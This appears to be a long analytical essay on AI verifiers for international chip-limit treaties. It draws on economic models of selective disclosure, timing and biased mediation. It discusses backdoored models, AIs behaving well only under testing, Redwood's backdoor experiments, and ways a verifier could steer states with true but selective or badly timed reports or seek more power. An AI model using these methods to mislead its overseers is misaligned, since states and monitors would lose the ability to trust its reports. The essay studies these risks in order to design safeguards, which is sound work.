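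Shulman gave Patel a reason to think that training an AI not to lie might work. Anyone with a hidden motive has to keep inventing a consistent story, while an honest person only has to remember what happened. Over a lifetime, the easiest way for a person to seem trustworthy is to be fairly trustworthy. Developers could put an AI under far more pressure to be honest by staging situations in which lying would benefit it and adjusting it every time they caught it in a lie. The result might be an AI whose goals still differed from its users' goals, but whose strong aversion to lying kept it from acting on those goals. Shulman thinks a rule against lying is easier to train than good intentions, because a trainer can see whether the system lied much sooner than whether it made the world better.

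However, training can correct only the lies that trainers catch, and Shulman thinks it quite plausible that an AI would learn to appear well-behaved during tests. An aversion to lying would also not stop a verifier from choosing which true statements to make.

Even if the verifier has no ambitions of its own, it could still serve someone else's. Shulman's main worry about a model shared by rivals is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model behave normally until it receives a password and then serve whoever planted it. He compares this to Russia or China buying Windows. Their experts could search the software for American backdoors, but they could not be sure of finding every one. Sharing the training data and source code would help, though programmers have hidden flaws even in code that anyone can read. Shulman wants governments to pay for research on the problem, since they will need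 to know whom their own AI systems obey anyway.

He also suggests that a state could benefit from a stronger AI it doesn't trust by having its own weaker AI cross-examine it and demand evidence for each step. This could work because checking an argument is often easier than discovering it. He cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to write programs with hidden backdoors while the researchers tested ways of stopping it. They made progress but did not stop every attempt. Cross-examination would work well for a mathematical proof, which both sides can see in full, but less well for a verifier's findings, because the evidence would often be in files that the treaty forbids the verifier to show.

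*Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that every method of checking an AI itself needs checking. It replies that states don't need certainty, only an agreement that is better for them than the alternative. A state that expected to lose a war within months might reasonably accept a 5% chance that the verifier secretly worked for its rival. This is a good argument for using an imperfect verifier, but it doesn't show that the verifier would be powerless, since the state would be accepting the risk of its power in exchange for peace.

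### Where the two views part

Shulman's worries about backdoors show that somebody can be hopeful about AI verifiers without thinking them safe by nature. The case for their power, in turn, depends on somebody having a choice about what they report. The remaining disagreement is about five questions:

- Can a verifier steer states using only true reports? Shulman points out that newspapers can stir up hatred of a group by reporting one true incident after another. If a verifier can do something similar, neither its reputation nor an aversion to lying will prevent it.
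- Can a state check advice that rests on files it is not allowed to see? The chance of exposure depends on this, and so does the value of cross-examination.
- Have people who held rivals' secrets used them? Inspectors and neutral intermediaries have been in roughly this position before. A long record of restraint would favour the hopeful view, although it would leave out any abuse that nobody discovered.
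- How do AI systems behave when they hold confidential information and have some reason to misuse it? Developers can try to build a system without ambitions, but only tests can show how far they have succeeded.
- Can the parties remove the information advantage by design, for instance by dividing the data or deleting it, and still catch cheating? If they can, much less depends on whether the verifier is loyal.

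## Steering states by what is reported and when

A verifier that never lies is much harder to expose than one that does, but it may still be free to choose which true findings to report, how precisely and when. Economists have studied all three choices, mostly for sellers, prosecutors and company managers. Their models show that true reports can strongly influence even a rational reader, depending on what the reader knows about whoever is reporting.

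### Why silence can give a reporter away

Two papers from 1981 give the best reason to think that selective reporting would fail. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller of boxed apples who can withhold information but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume that the box is empty. He therefore gains nothing by being vague, and he states the exact number.

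Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any data about his product but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer should adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

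The same reasoning could restrain a verifier that A knows favours B. Suppose a treaty caps each party at 500,000 chips and B has 450,000. If the verifier reported only that B had "at most 700,000", A would assume B had 700,000 and protest. The verifier would help B more by giving the exact figure.

But A has to know which way the verifier is biased. Apple buyers know that every seller wants a higher price, so they know which way to be suspicious. A vague report from a supposedly neutral verifier gives A no such guidance. The verifier may be hiding how many chips B has because it secretly favours B, or how few because it wants to stir up trouble. States will not open their files to a verifier without a reputation for neutrality, but that reputation removes one of their defences against selective reporting.

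### When nobody knows what the verifier found

Buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence only if they also know that the seller has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He argued that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

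A verifier's silence is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is violating the treaty. The verifier finds 80% of existing violations, and A trusts it to report every one it finds. This year it reports nothing about B. As far as A knows, either B is compliant, which has probability 0.7, or B is violating the treaty and the verifier missed it, which has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A's belief that B is violating the treaty falls to

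0.06 / (0.7 + 0.06) = 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%.

If the verifier has proof of a violation and is hiding it, A's belief still falls to 8%, because A observes the same silence. The verifier has removed most of A's suspicion without stating anything. A better detector would mislead A more. If A knew that the verifier found 95% of violations, silence would lower A's belief to 2%.

Suspicion of the verifier only partly protects A. If A thinks there is an even chance that the verifier hides whatever it finds, silence lowers A's belief in a violation from 30% to 20%, instead of to 8%. If A is certain that the verifier hides everything, its belief stays at 30%. So if A acts only when it thinks a violation is at least 50% likely, the verifier's silence will never lead it to act, however little it trusts the verifier.

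Apple buyers can be harsher because a seller with good news would have announced it. A would have the same reason to be harsh if the verifier could prove compliance as well as violations. Suppose the verifier discovers the truth about B 80% of the time, whatever the truth is, and A knows the verifier favours B. The verifier will publish proof that B is compliant and hide proof that B is not. It will then be silent whenever B is in violation (probability 0.3) and when B is compliant but the verifier cannot prove it (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). If A hears nothing, it should raise its belief that B is in violation to 0.3 / 0.44, or about 68%, and act, so hiding the proof does not help B.

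This defence weakens when the verifier is less informed. If it discovers the truth only half the time, its silence raises A's belief to 46%, which is too low for A to act, so hiding the proof works again. With these numbers, the verifier must discover the truth at least 57% of the time before A will act on its silence.

A treaty could therefore limit the verifier's ability to influence states by staying silent. It could require a finding on every party at every reporting date, even if the finding is only that the evidence was insufficient. Forethought's auditor would also state how good its access was, so readers could judge how much it could have found. Both measures depend on the verifier's own account of what it knows. They also require the verifier to be able to prove compliance, which is hard when a country has promised that it has no secret projects anywhere within its borders.

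### A category that is true of everyone in it

A verifier can also influence a state by reporting on every party but choosing its categories carefully. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, while the prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full outcome honestly.

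If 70% of defendants are innocent, an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

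The same numbers apply to a verifier that wants A to act against B, for instance by suspending A's own obligations. The verifier labels each party "concern" or "clear". "Concern" might mean that a party's records contain at least one irregularity from a long list, which is true of every party given that label. The verifier chooses the list so that the label applies to all violators and three-sevenths of compliant parties.

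| | "Concern" | "Clear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is violating the treaty | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B is compliant | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the report | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A's belief that B is violating the treaty | 50% | 0% | |

After a report of "concern", A thinks a violation is exactly 50% likely, which leaves it indifferent between acting and not acting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent reader does what the sender wants, so A acts. If the verifier reported "concern" in slightly fewer of the cases without a violation, A would prefer to act. The verifier has raised the chance that A acts from 30% to 60%.

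A's beliefs still average out to where they started, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the beliefs a sender can produce in a rational receiver. The verifier's reports leave A just suspicious enough to act in 60% of cases and not suspicious at all in the other 40%.

A gains nothing from these reports. Without a verifier, it would never act and would be wrong 30% of the time, missing every violator. With the "concern" category, it catches every violator but also acts against compliant parties, so it is still wrong 30% of the time. An exact report would have eliminated both errors.

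A verifier can use the same method to keep a state from acting. Suppose A initially thinks a violation is 60% likely and would act if it heard nothing more. The verifier could put all compliant parties and two-thirds of violators in a category called "no decisive evidence". A would think a violation 50% likely for parties in that category, and if it chose not to act at 50%, the chance that it acted would fall from 100% to 20%.

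These tricks work because A faces an all-or-nothing choice, so a belief of 49% leads to the same decision as a belief of 1%. If A's response rose in proportion to its belief, and the verifier wanted as large a response as possible, no choice of categories would raise the average response. Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a politician can choose any policy on a scale and a lobbyist wants it further towards one end. The lobbyist's best plan is to commission either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how closely their interests align. States could therefore make themselves harder to steer by replacing a single drastic sanction with a graduated series of small ones.

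A state's own intelligence also helps, because even a little extra information can benefit a reader that the verifier has left exactly undecided. If A demanded a belief of 60% before acting, the verifier would have to narrow its category, and the chance of action would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Why the reporting rule has to be known

The "concern" category raises the chance of action to 0.6 only if A knows the verifier's rule for assigning parties to it and believes the verifier will follow that rule. If the verifier could secretly put any party in the category, it would put every party there. If A expected this, A would learn nothing from the word "concern" and would not act. Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender avoids this problem by committing to a rule before learning the result.

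They show that communicating without this commitment cannot give the sender a larger gain from a rational reader, so 0.6 is the highest chance of action the verifier could achieve in the example. A reader who wrongly thought the verifier was following the rule could be led to act more often. If the verifier secretly put every party in the "concern" category while A still believed that the category covered only three-sevenths of compliant parties, A would act every time.

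Public code and attestation, which are meant to keep a verifier honest, therefore also give it the commitment it needs to persuade. They prevent secret changes to the reporting rule but don't make the rule a good one. Whoever chooses the reporting categories has the influence, and that could be treaty drafters who never see any secret data.

A verifier that can investigate freely may persuade less effectively than one that follows a fixed procedure. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender that publicly commits to one test but can then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. The sender does worse than it would with full commitment if its audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it can run and selective disclosure could benefit it after the original test. A state should be similarly wary of a verifier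 that can keep searching a rival's files until it finds something that looks bad.

Commitment is not always necessary, however. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes tests that produce the same beliefs as full commitment even though the sender chooses which results to disclose. Readers allow for this choice when they interpret the results. The method works only if disclosing nothing leads to the action the sender likes least. This is the case when a verifier wants A to act and A does nothing unless it hears of a problem.

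### What a monopoly on certificates is worth

So far the verifier has wanted a particular decision, but it might instead want something for itself. If it alone can certify compliance, it may be able to get what it wants while revealing very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied a monopoly certifier that finds out what sellers know and chooses what to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, the certifier's best policy is to reveal only whether quality meets a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

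Suppose that sellers' goods are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, spread evenly across the range, and that buyers assume a good without a certificate is worthless. If every seller obtains a certificate, certified goods are worth 50 on average, so buyers will pay 50 for one. Every seller will then pay up to 50 for the certificate, and the certifier takes the whole gain. If the certifier published exact values instead, the most profitable fee would still be 50, but only sellers whose goods are worth at least 50 would pay it, so the certifier would earn an average of 25 per seller.

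A treaty would probably fix its verifier's budget, so the verifier could not raise its fees. But a state will concede a lot to get a certificate if other states would otherwise conclude that it is cheating or refuse to sell it advanced chips. An operator might get a longer contract or fewer audits of its own work. A party that had secretly captured the verifier might demand wider access to a rival's laboratories and call this a condition of certification. An AI with goals of its own might ask for more data, a longer memory or more discretion in its reports, all of which would make it more powerful later.

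A bare certificate also makes a state that stays far below the treaty's limits look the same as one that only just meets them. The more careful state cannot show the difference without opening its files to its rivals, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with the verifier.

Lizzeri's result carries over only in part, because his sellers cannot change the quality of their goods, while states choose whether to comply. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have a reason to invest in quality only if the certifier reveals information. If every state received a certificate whatever it did, none would have a reason to obey the treaty. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose quality and find that a certifier raises it, though not as far as full information would. The certifier can carry out its best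 policy in many ways, from full disclosure to partial and noisy disclosure. A verifier that wanted its treaty to survive would therefore have to reveal more than Lizzeri's monopolist, but it might still reveal less than the parties would like.

One advantage of secrecy is that it makes a verifier harder to corrupt. *Opacity and honest certification* notes that nobody needs to bribe Lizzeri's almost silent certifier, because everyone gets its certificate. A verifier whose certificates separated cheats from compliant states would be more useful, but cheats would also have more reason to bribe it.

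Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation, which suggests appointing a second verifier. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) reviews later work, which found that the effect of competition depends on what information each sender can produce, though full disclosure can arise when the senders want opposite things. Two verifiers, one leaning towards A and the other towards B, would come closest to that condition. But two systems would then hold every party's secrets, and spies could target either one.

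### Five days before a vote

A verifier that reports every finding in full may still be able to choose when to report it. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models a sender who has information the public cannot immediately check and who cares what the public believes on a fixed date, such as election day. Early release allows more time for scrutiny, which helps senders with sound claims and hurts the others. Early release also makes a claim more credible, because it suggests that the sender does not fear scrutiny. In the model, senders release sound claims as soon as they can and tend to delay weak ones.

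They give the example of FBI director James Comey, who announced eleven days before the 2016 US presidential election that the FBI was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He told Congress that the FBI could not yet say whether the new material was significant. He wrote that he had been briefed on it only the day before, but his critics said the FBI had had access to the emails for weeks. Whichever account was right, voters had to decide before they knew what the material meant.

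A treaty vote could create the same difficulty. Suppose that members are about to vote on suspending B's right to buy advanced chips, and that the verifier finds that one of B's data centres used far more electricity in March than B declared. Suppose also that 90% of violators have such a discrepancy in their records, but so do 30% of compliant parties. Starting from 30%, the finding raises the members' belief that B is violating the treaty to

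(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48, or about 56%.

That is enough for members who act at 50%. If B is compliant, it can explain the discrepancy, perhaps as a failure in the cooling system, but it needs 30 days to collect the repair records and let foreign engineers inspect the site.

If the verifier publishes the finding 60 days before the vote, a compliant B can clear its name with a month to spare. A violator will have no good explanation, so members will suspend B only if it has violated the treaty. If the verifier publishes five days before the vote, it still makes no false statement and leaves nothing out, but no explanation can arrive in time, so members will suspend B whether or not it has violated the treaty. There is a 44% chance that B is innocent, in which case its proof will arrive 25 days too late.

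Rebuttals can take more or less than 30 days. One version of the model that Gratton and colleagues analyse lets a rebuttal arrive at any moment, with the same chance each day. If the average wait is 30 days, the chance that an innocent party's rebuttal arrives within t days is 1 − e^(−t/30), or about 15% for five days and 86% for sixty. If members vote after five days without a rebuttal from B, their belief that B is a violator should rise only from 56% to 60%. If they vote after sixty days without one, it should rise to about 90%.

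Members who suspected the verifier of waiting would discount a late finding. Suppose that one finding in ten would naturally turn up in the last five days before a vote, and that members think the verifier knows whether B has an explanation. They expect it to publish immediately if B has none, but to save the finding for the last five days half the time if B has one. The chance of a finding being published in those five days is then 55% if B is innocent and 10% if B is guilty, so a late finding should lower the members' belief that B is guilty to 19%. They would not suspend B, so waiting would not have worked.

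If they trusted the verifier never to wait, the same late finding would leave their belief at 56% and they would vote to suspend. Trust therefore lets a verifier steer states by delaying a report, just as it lets it steer them by staying silent. In Gratton and colleagues' model, where readers are suspicious, a sender with a weak claim gains nothing by choosing one late date over another, because the loss of credibility cancels out the benefit of avoiding scrutiny.

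A late report still does not prove bad faith. Some findings do turn up just before a vote, so readers cannot dismiss every late one. Gratton and colleagues also show that a sender with a sound claim may delay if extra doubt would hurt it more than extra confidence would help. A cautious operator might wait in order to recheck a serious accusation.

The evidence from real cases is limited. Gratton and colleagues examined 15 scandals from the first terms of five US presidents and used later evidence to class each as real or fake. The fake ones came closer to the election, though over whole terms the difference could be chance (p = 0.114). It is clearer among the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks before an election (p = 0.003). They also found that American companies going public tended to leave investors less time between the announcement and the first day of trading if they went on to do worse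 than the market over five years. The results over three years fit the model less well.

Nobody has tested the theory on arms-control inspectors, although their reports on Iraq in December 1998 and on Iran in 2025 each came shortly before air strikes.

A verifier that favoured B could also hold back a sound finding until the day after the vote. Members would then vote after its silence had lowered their estimate of the probability of a violation to 8%. When the verifier released the finding, it could say that its checks had only just finished.

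### Dates, thresholds and duties to report

A treaty could take away some of these choices by requiring reports on fixed dates, such as the first day of every quarter, and forbidding any vote on them for the next 60 days. The verifier could then no longer publish five days before a vote, and an innocent party would usually have time to answer. Gratton and colleagues note that more than a third of the world's countries have a milder version of this rule, a ban on campaigning for one or more days before an election. A gap of only a day or two between a report and a vote would be too short if the finding takes 30 days to rebut.

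Even with fixed reporting dates, the verifier still decides when a suspicion has become a finding. If it wanted to protect B, it could describe its analysis as incomplete and wait until the next quarter to report. A dated log of its work, sealed against later changes, would help the parties discover such delays afterwards, though they might still disagree about when the evidence was strong enough to report.

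Fixed reporting dates can also be dangerous. If the verifier learns that B will finish a forbidden training run in two weeks, A cannot wait three months to be told. The treaty would need an exception for emergencies, and if the verifier decides what counts as one, it recovers much of its control over timing. The parties could limit the damage by letting an emergency report trigger only temporary measures, which would lapse unless the parties renewed them after hearing B's answer.

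Published thresholds solve the problem of vague categories. If the treaty says that the verifier must report any party with more than 500,000 chips, the verifier cannot stretch "concern" to cover whichever parties it likes. It can still decide where to look for chips and, unless the rules are very detailed, whether to count broken ones or those still in their crates. Drafters could also misuse the threshold by setting it to catch all violators and three-sevenths of compliant parties, which would steer A exactly as the "concern" category did. But this would still be an improvement, because every party could see the threshold and argue about it before signing.

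The verifier could give exact figures instead. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels for household products. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy use and cost. If the verifier reports exact figures, it has no categories to manipulate. But more precise reports also reveal more to the parties' rivals, and the parties agreed to use a verifier partly to keep exact figures from them.

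Major medical journals, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, will not consider a randomised trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A similar rule could limit the verifier's choice of what to examine, by making it register its checks before it sees any data and then report the result of each. It could not keep searching B's files for something suspicious while leaving A's alone. But it would also need the parties' permission to follow up an unexpected clue, and asking might warn a cheat.

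Unlike these rules, a duty to report everything material would forbid the silence that lowered A's belief to 8%. American prosecutors have a similar duty under *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the Supreme Court held that failing to disclose material evidence in the defendant's favour violates due process. But Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor obeys this rule completely and still doubles the conviction rate, because he chooses what to investigate. A verifier with the same duty could likewise examine only the files likely to contain irregularities. It would also have to judge what was "material", and a broad interpretation would expose secrets that the treaty was supposed to protect.

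The duty could make a secret breach more effective. When A thought there was an even chance that the verifier was hiding what it found, silence left A's belief at 20%. If A trusts the new duty, silence lowers its belief to 8%, so a verifier that breaks the duty will mislead A more than before. To enforce the duty, somebody must be able to see what the verifier saw, and that person would have the same information advantage over the parties.

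## Advice that no party can check

A finding describes what a party has done, such as "B has 450,000 chips", while advice tells a party what to do, such as wait a month or lower its demands. If the verifier publishes a finding to every member, B can dispute it and the others can compare it with their own intelligence. The verifier may give advice to one state in private and base it on another state's secrets. "Do not suspend B, because its generals have already planned their response" could be excellent advice to A, but the verifier cannot show A the plans without breaking its promise to B.

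If a state asks for proof of the verifier's advice, an honest verifier has to refuse because the proof would reveal another party's secrets, and a dishonest one can refuse in the same words. The state has almost no chance of discovering those secrets itself. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this gives the verifier a great deal of real authority, provided the state expects the verifier's advice to be good on average.

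### Who gets the 20 units

Suppose A and B are negotiating a limit on the number of chips each may own, counted in tens of thousands. A wants the highest limit it can get and will accept nothing below 60, while B wants the lowest and will accept nothing above 80. Both prefer any limit between 60 and 80 to no treaty, so they have 20 units to divide. The verifier knows both figures because it has read each side's instructions to its negotiators.

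Suppose A will accept no less than 60 and B will accept no more than 80. The verifier can propose 61 and tell A that B will go no higher, so that A gains 1 unit and B gains 19. Or it can propose 79 and tell B that A will go no lower, which reverses the gains. A hears the same sentence whether B's real maximum is 61 or 80. The verifier may not need to lie, because it can truthfully tell A that B will accept 61, and A may well take this to mean that B will accept nothing higher.

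A can test the claim only by refusing the proposal. Suppose A expects to lose the treaty if the claim is true and to settle at 70 if it is false. Refusing then brings A either nothing or 10 units, while accepting 61 brings 1 unit for certain. A should accept 61 only if it is at least 90% confident that the claim is true. The threshold falls to 80% for a limit of 62 and 50% for 65. If both states are 80% confident in what they are told, the verifier can obtain any limit from 62 to 78, so it controls 16 of the 20 units.

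If the states required the verifier always to propose the midpoint, 70, A could use its own minimum of 60 to work out that B's maximum is 2 × 70 − 60 = 80. Any rule exact enough for A to check would also expose B's secret. If the verifier instead picked a limit at random between 60 and 80, a proposal of 61 would reveal much less, but A could not tell an honest draw from a dishonest one. Fixed code in a sealed processor could solve this for a single number, because both states could confirm that the program draws fairly without seeing each other's figures. But advice based on a thousand pages of war plans requires judgement, which nobody can write down as a short program.

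In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over a similar fixed gain, with one copy of a model as the seller and another as the buyer. In the shortest version, one side made a single offer and the other could only accept or reject it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the offer as the seller, it took an average of 69% of the gain in the deals it closed if it knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97% if both sides knew each other's exact limits. With six messages instead of two, its share fell to 75%. A state that can make counteroffers is therefore likely to do better than one that can only accept or reject the verifier's proposal.

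### Why a mediator that wants only peace is not believed

A would be harder to mislead if it asked why the verifier was urging it to concede. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, models a mediator who knows something about whether one state would fight and can tell the other. He concludes that the other state will not believe a neutral mediator who cares only about avoiding war.

His own illustration, scaled to a prize of 100, shows why. A holds 60 of the 100. A war would give A a 40% chance of winning the whole prize and cost it 30. The war would cost B anything from 0 to 40, with every figure equally likely, so there is an even chance that B would rather fight than leave A with 60. The mediator has information about whether B would fight, but it is wrong 40% of the time. If A believes the mediator, it will try to keep 50 when it hears that B will probably not fight, and only about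 42 when it hears that B probably will. Kydd's formulas then give these chances of war:

| What the mediator knows | It says B will probably not fight | It says B will probably fight |
|---|---|---|
| B will probably not fight | 20% | 3% |
| B will probably fight | 30% | 5% |

War is less likely if the mediator says that B will probably fight, whatever the mediator knows. A mediator that wants only peace will therefore always say so. A will realize this, so it will learn nothing from the warning.

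A will believe a mediator who favors A, provided the bias is strong but not extreme, because such a mediator doesn't want A to concede needlessly. With these numbers, a mediator who dislikes war as much as A does must value A's share of the prize at between 78% and 138% of the value A puts on it. A mediator below that range would exaggerate the danger to get a peaceful deal, and one above it would hide the danger to stop A from conceding.

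Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro), to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Two cases cannot establish the theory, and Kydd notes that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the invasion threat mattered. He also cites a study of crises between 1918 and 1988 in which states challenging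 the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally, as his theory predicts. But many of those mediators were great powers, which could have used bribes and threats instead of information.

Letting the parties inspect the AI's aims would not automatically solve this problem. In Kydd's model, A already knows what the mediator wants. If inspection showed that the AI wanted only peace, A would have strong reason to ignore its warnings. To be believed, the AI would have to want to answer accurately, whatever happened next. Kydd gives the example of a stranger who asks you the time. The stranger can believe you because you have no stake in what they do with the answer.

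Kydd objects to a branch of economics that treats the mediator as an automaton following a rule, because real mediators have preferences and would not deliberately let a war happen. An AI might be such an automaton. Hörner and colleagues' mediator would also have to be indifferent to the outcome, since it must sometimes walk away and allow a war. But developers may not want to build an AI that answers honestly when honesty means a 20% chance of war and a lie would mean 3%. The parties would also have to confirm that the AI really aims to be honest in such cases, and attestation can't settle this because it shows which model is running, not what its aims are.

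An AI could also serve as the biased mediator that Kydd recommends. He thinks good mediators are rare because people who know B well tend to sympathize with B, as Haig did with Britain. An AI could read all of B's files and still favor A. But B would have to let an AI that favors its rival read those files, and would presumably agree only if its own AI could read A's files.

In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues accept that bias makes a mediator more credible but argue that other things do too. Democratic governments, for example, risk more by deceiving the parties because their press is more likely to find out. A journalist cannot compare a verifier's private advice with sealed files, so the press would be a weak safeguard here.

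### How easily people are persuaded

The states in Kydd's model ignore a speaker who has a motive to mislead them. Real officials might not, particularly if the speaker is very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments they rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved people further than every group of humans did:

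| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching that let them study the AI, 43 of them returned and still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

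The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it match their message length and writing speed. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

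Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. But a state that had signed a treaty the day after such a conversation would still be bound by it.

None of this shows that an AI could persuade a government to accept a bad treaty. The participants were paid volunteers deciding alone, with at most £1 at stake. Government analysts work in teams, may have days to consider a proposal, and would know that an AI had written it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew little (7.0 points), but even the better-informed participants were not professional analysts.

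The result about accuracy is more worrying for governments. Analysts can catch many false claims by looking them up, but they cannot look up a claim about B's secret files. Other research suggests that people are bad at noticing when an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of 2,012 people, average accuracy at detecting bias ranged from 3% to 35% across the five conditions.

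Governments could accept only short written advice and give their analysts time to study it, the same limits that removed the AI's lead. A verifier under those limits might still be as persuasive as a coached debater, but governments have long experience dealing with persuasive people.

### Language models as mediators

Researchers have begun to test AI mediators that know both sides' private preferences. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with an angry customer played by an AI. They had to settle a refund, two hostile reviews and any apologies. Some had an AI mediator, some an untrained human mediator and some no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about every issue.

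The AI mediator took 38% of its opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and the sellers' messages became less angry, fearful or sad after it spoke. When the two sides cared about different things, so that trades could benefit both, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056). Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Hale and Gratch caution that their human mediators were novices and that disputes between two people might go differently.

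Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator told to maximize the two sides' total gains, with each side free to refuse its proposals. When the mediator knew both sides' exact values, the outcomes were close to the best possible. On the same problems, models negotiating directly did better when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods than when they knew its exact values, because exact values could lead them to bargain harder and lose some of the joint gain. This supports the hopeful view that a mediator can use secrets better than the parties could.

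Real disputes may be harder. *ProMediConv* (2026) tested language models on 972 Chinese legal mediation cases and found persistent weaknesses. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) is closer to the treaty case in that its AI mediator meets each negotiator privately before the talks, but the dispute is between roommates.

These experiments test whether an AI mediator is useful, not whether it could favour one side without being detected. To test for undetected favouritism, researchers could give a mediator both limits from the chip example, secretly instruct it to favour B, and measure how far below 70 it could push the agreement before A became suspicious. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

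### What a party can check

A can use its satellites and sensors to catch false advice that rests on something physical. If the verifier urges A to accept a low limit because B is about to open a huge data centre, A can look for the building and its power lines. Satellites and sensors cannot detect B's negotiating limit, though a spy in B's foreign ministry might learn it. With a 5% chance of exposure per lie, a verifier that lied 20 times would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95^20), but a single lie at a decisive moment would probably succeed.

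Test cases with known answers can catch consistent bias and ordinary incompetence. The parties could write files for two imaginary states, set their limits at 60 and 80, and see what the verifier proposes. They could then swap the states' names, or the order in which the verifier hears from them, and rerun the test. Order can greatly affect the results current models produce. In six-message bargaining with full information, Erdogan and colleagues found that sellers run by xAI's Grok 4.7 took 99% of the gain when they spoke first and 17% when they spoke second.

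If a verifier favoured B in one case out of ten, testers would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This assumes the verifier behaves the same way in tests as in real cases. A hidden flaw that activated only when real states' names appeared would go undetected in every test that used imaginary names, and a capable model might recognise a test from other clues.

Later events can expose a false prediction only if the advice leaves the prediction testable. If the verifier says that B will finish a forbidden training run by June unless A acts, and A does nothing, A can see in June whether the verifier was right. But if the verifier says that B will walk out unless A accepts 61, and A accepts, A does not see what B would have done otherwise. B might reveal years later that it would have accepted 80, but it has little reason to tell a rival that it got a bargain.

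A could refuse some proposals to see what happens. A risks least when the verifier offers it least, since turning down 61 risks only 1 unit. Refusing is far more dangerous when the advice is about avoiding a war. Predictions stated as probabilities are even harder to check. A would need roughly 40 comparable cases to tell whether events the verifier called 70% likely happened 70% of the time or only half the time, and few states have 40 similar crises with the same rival.

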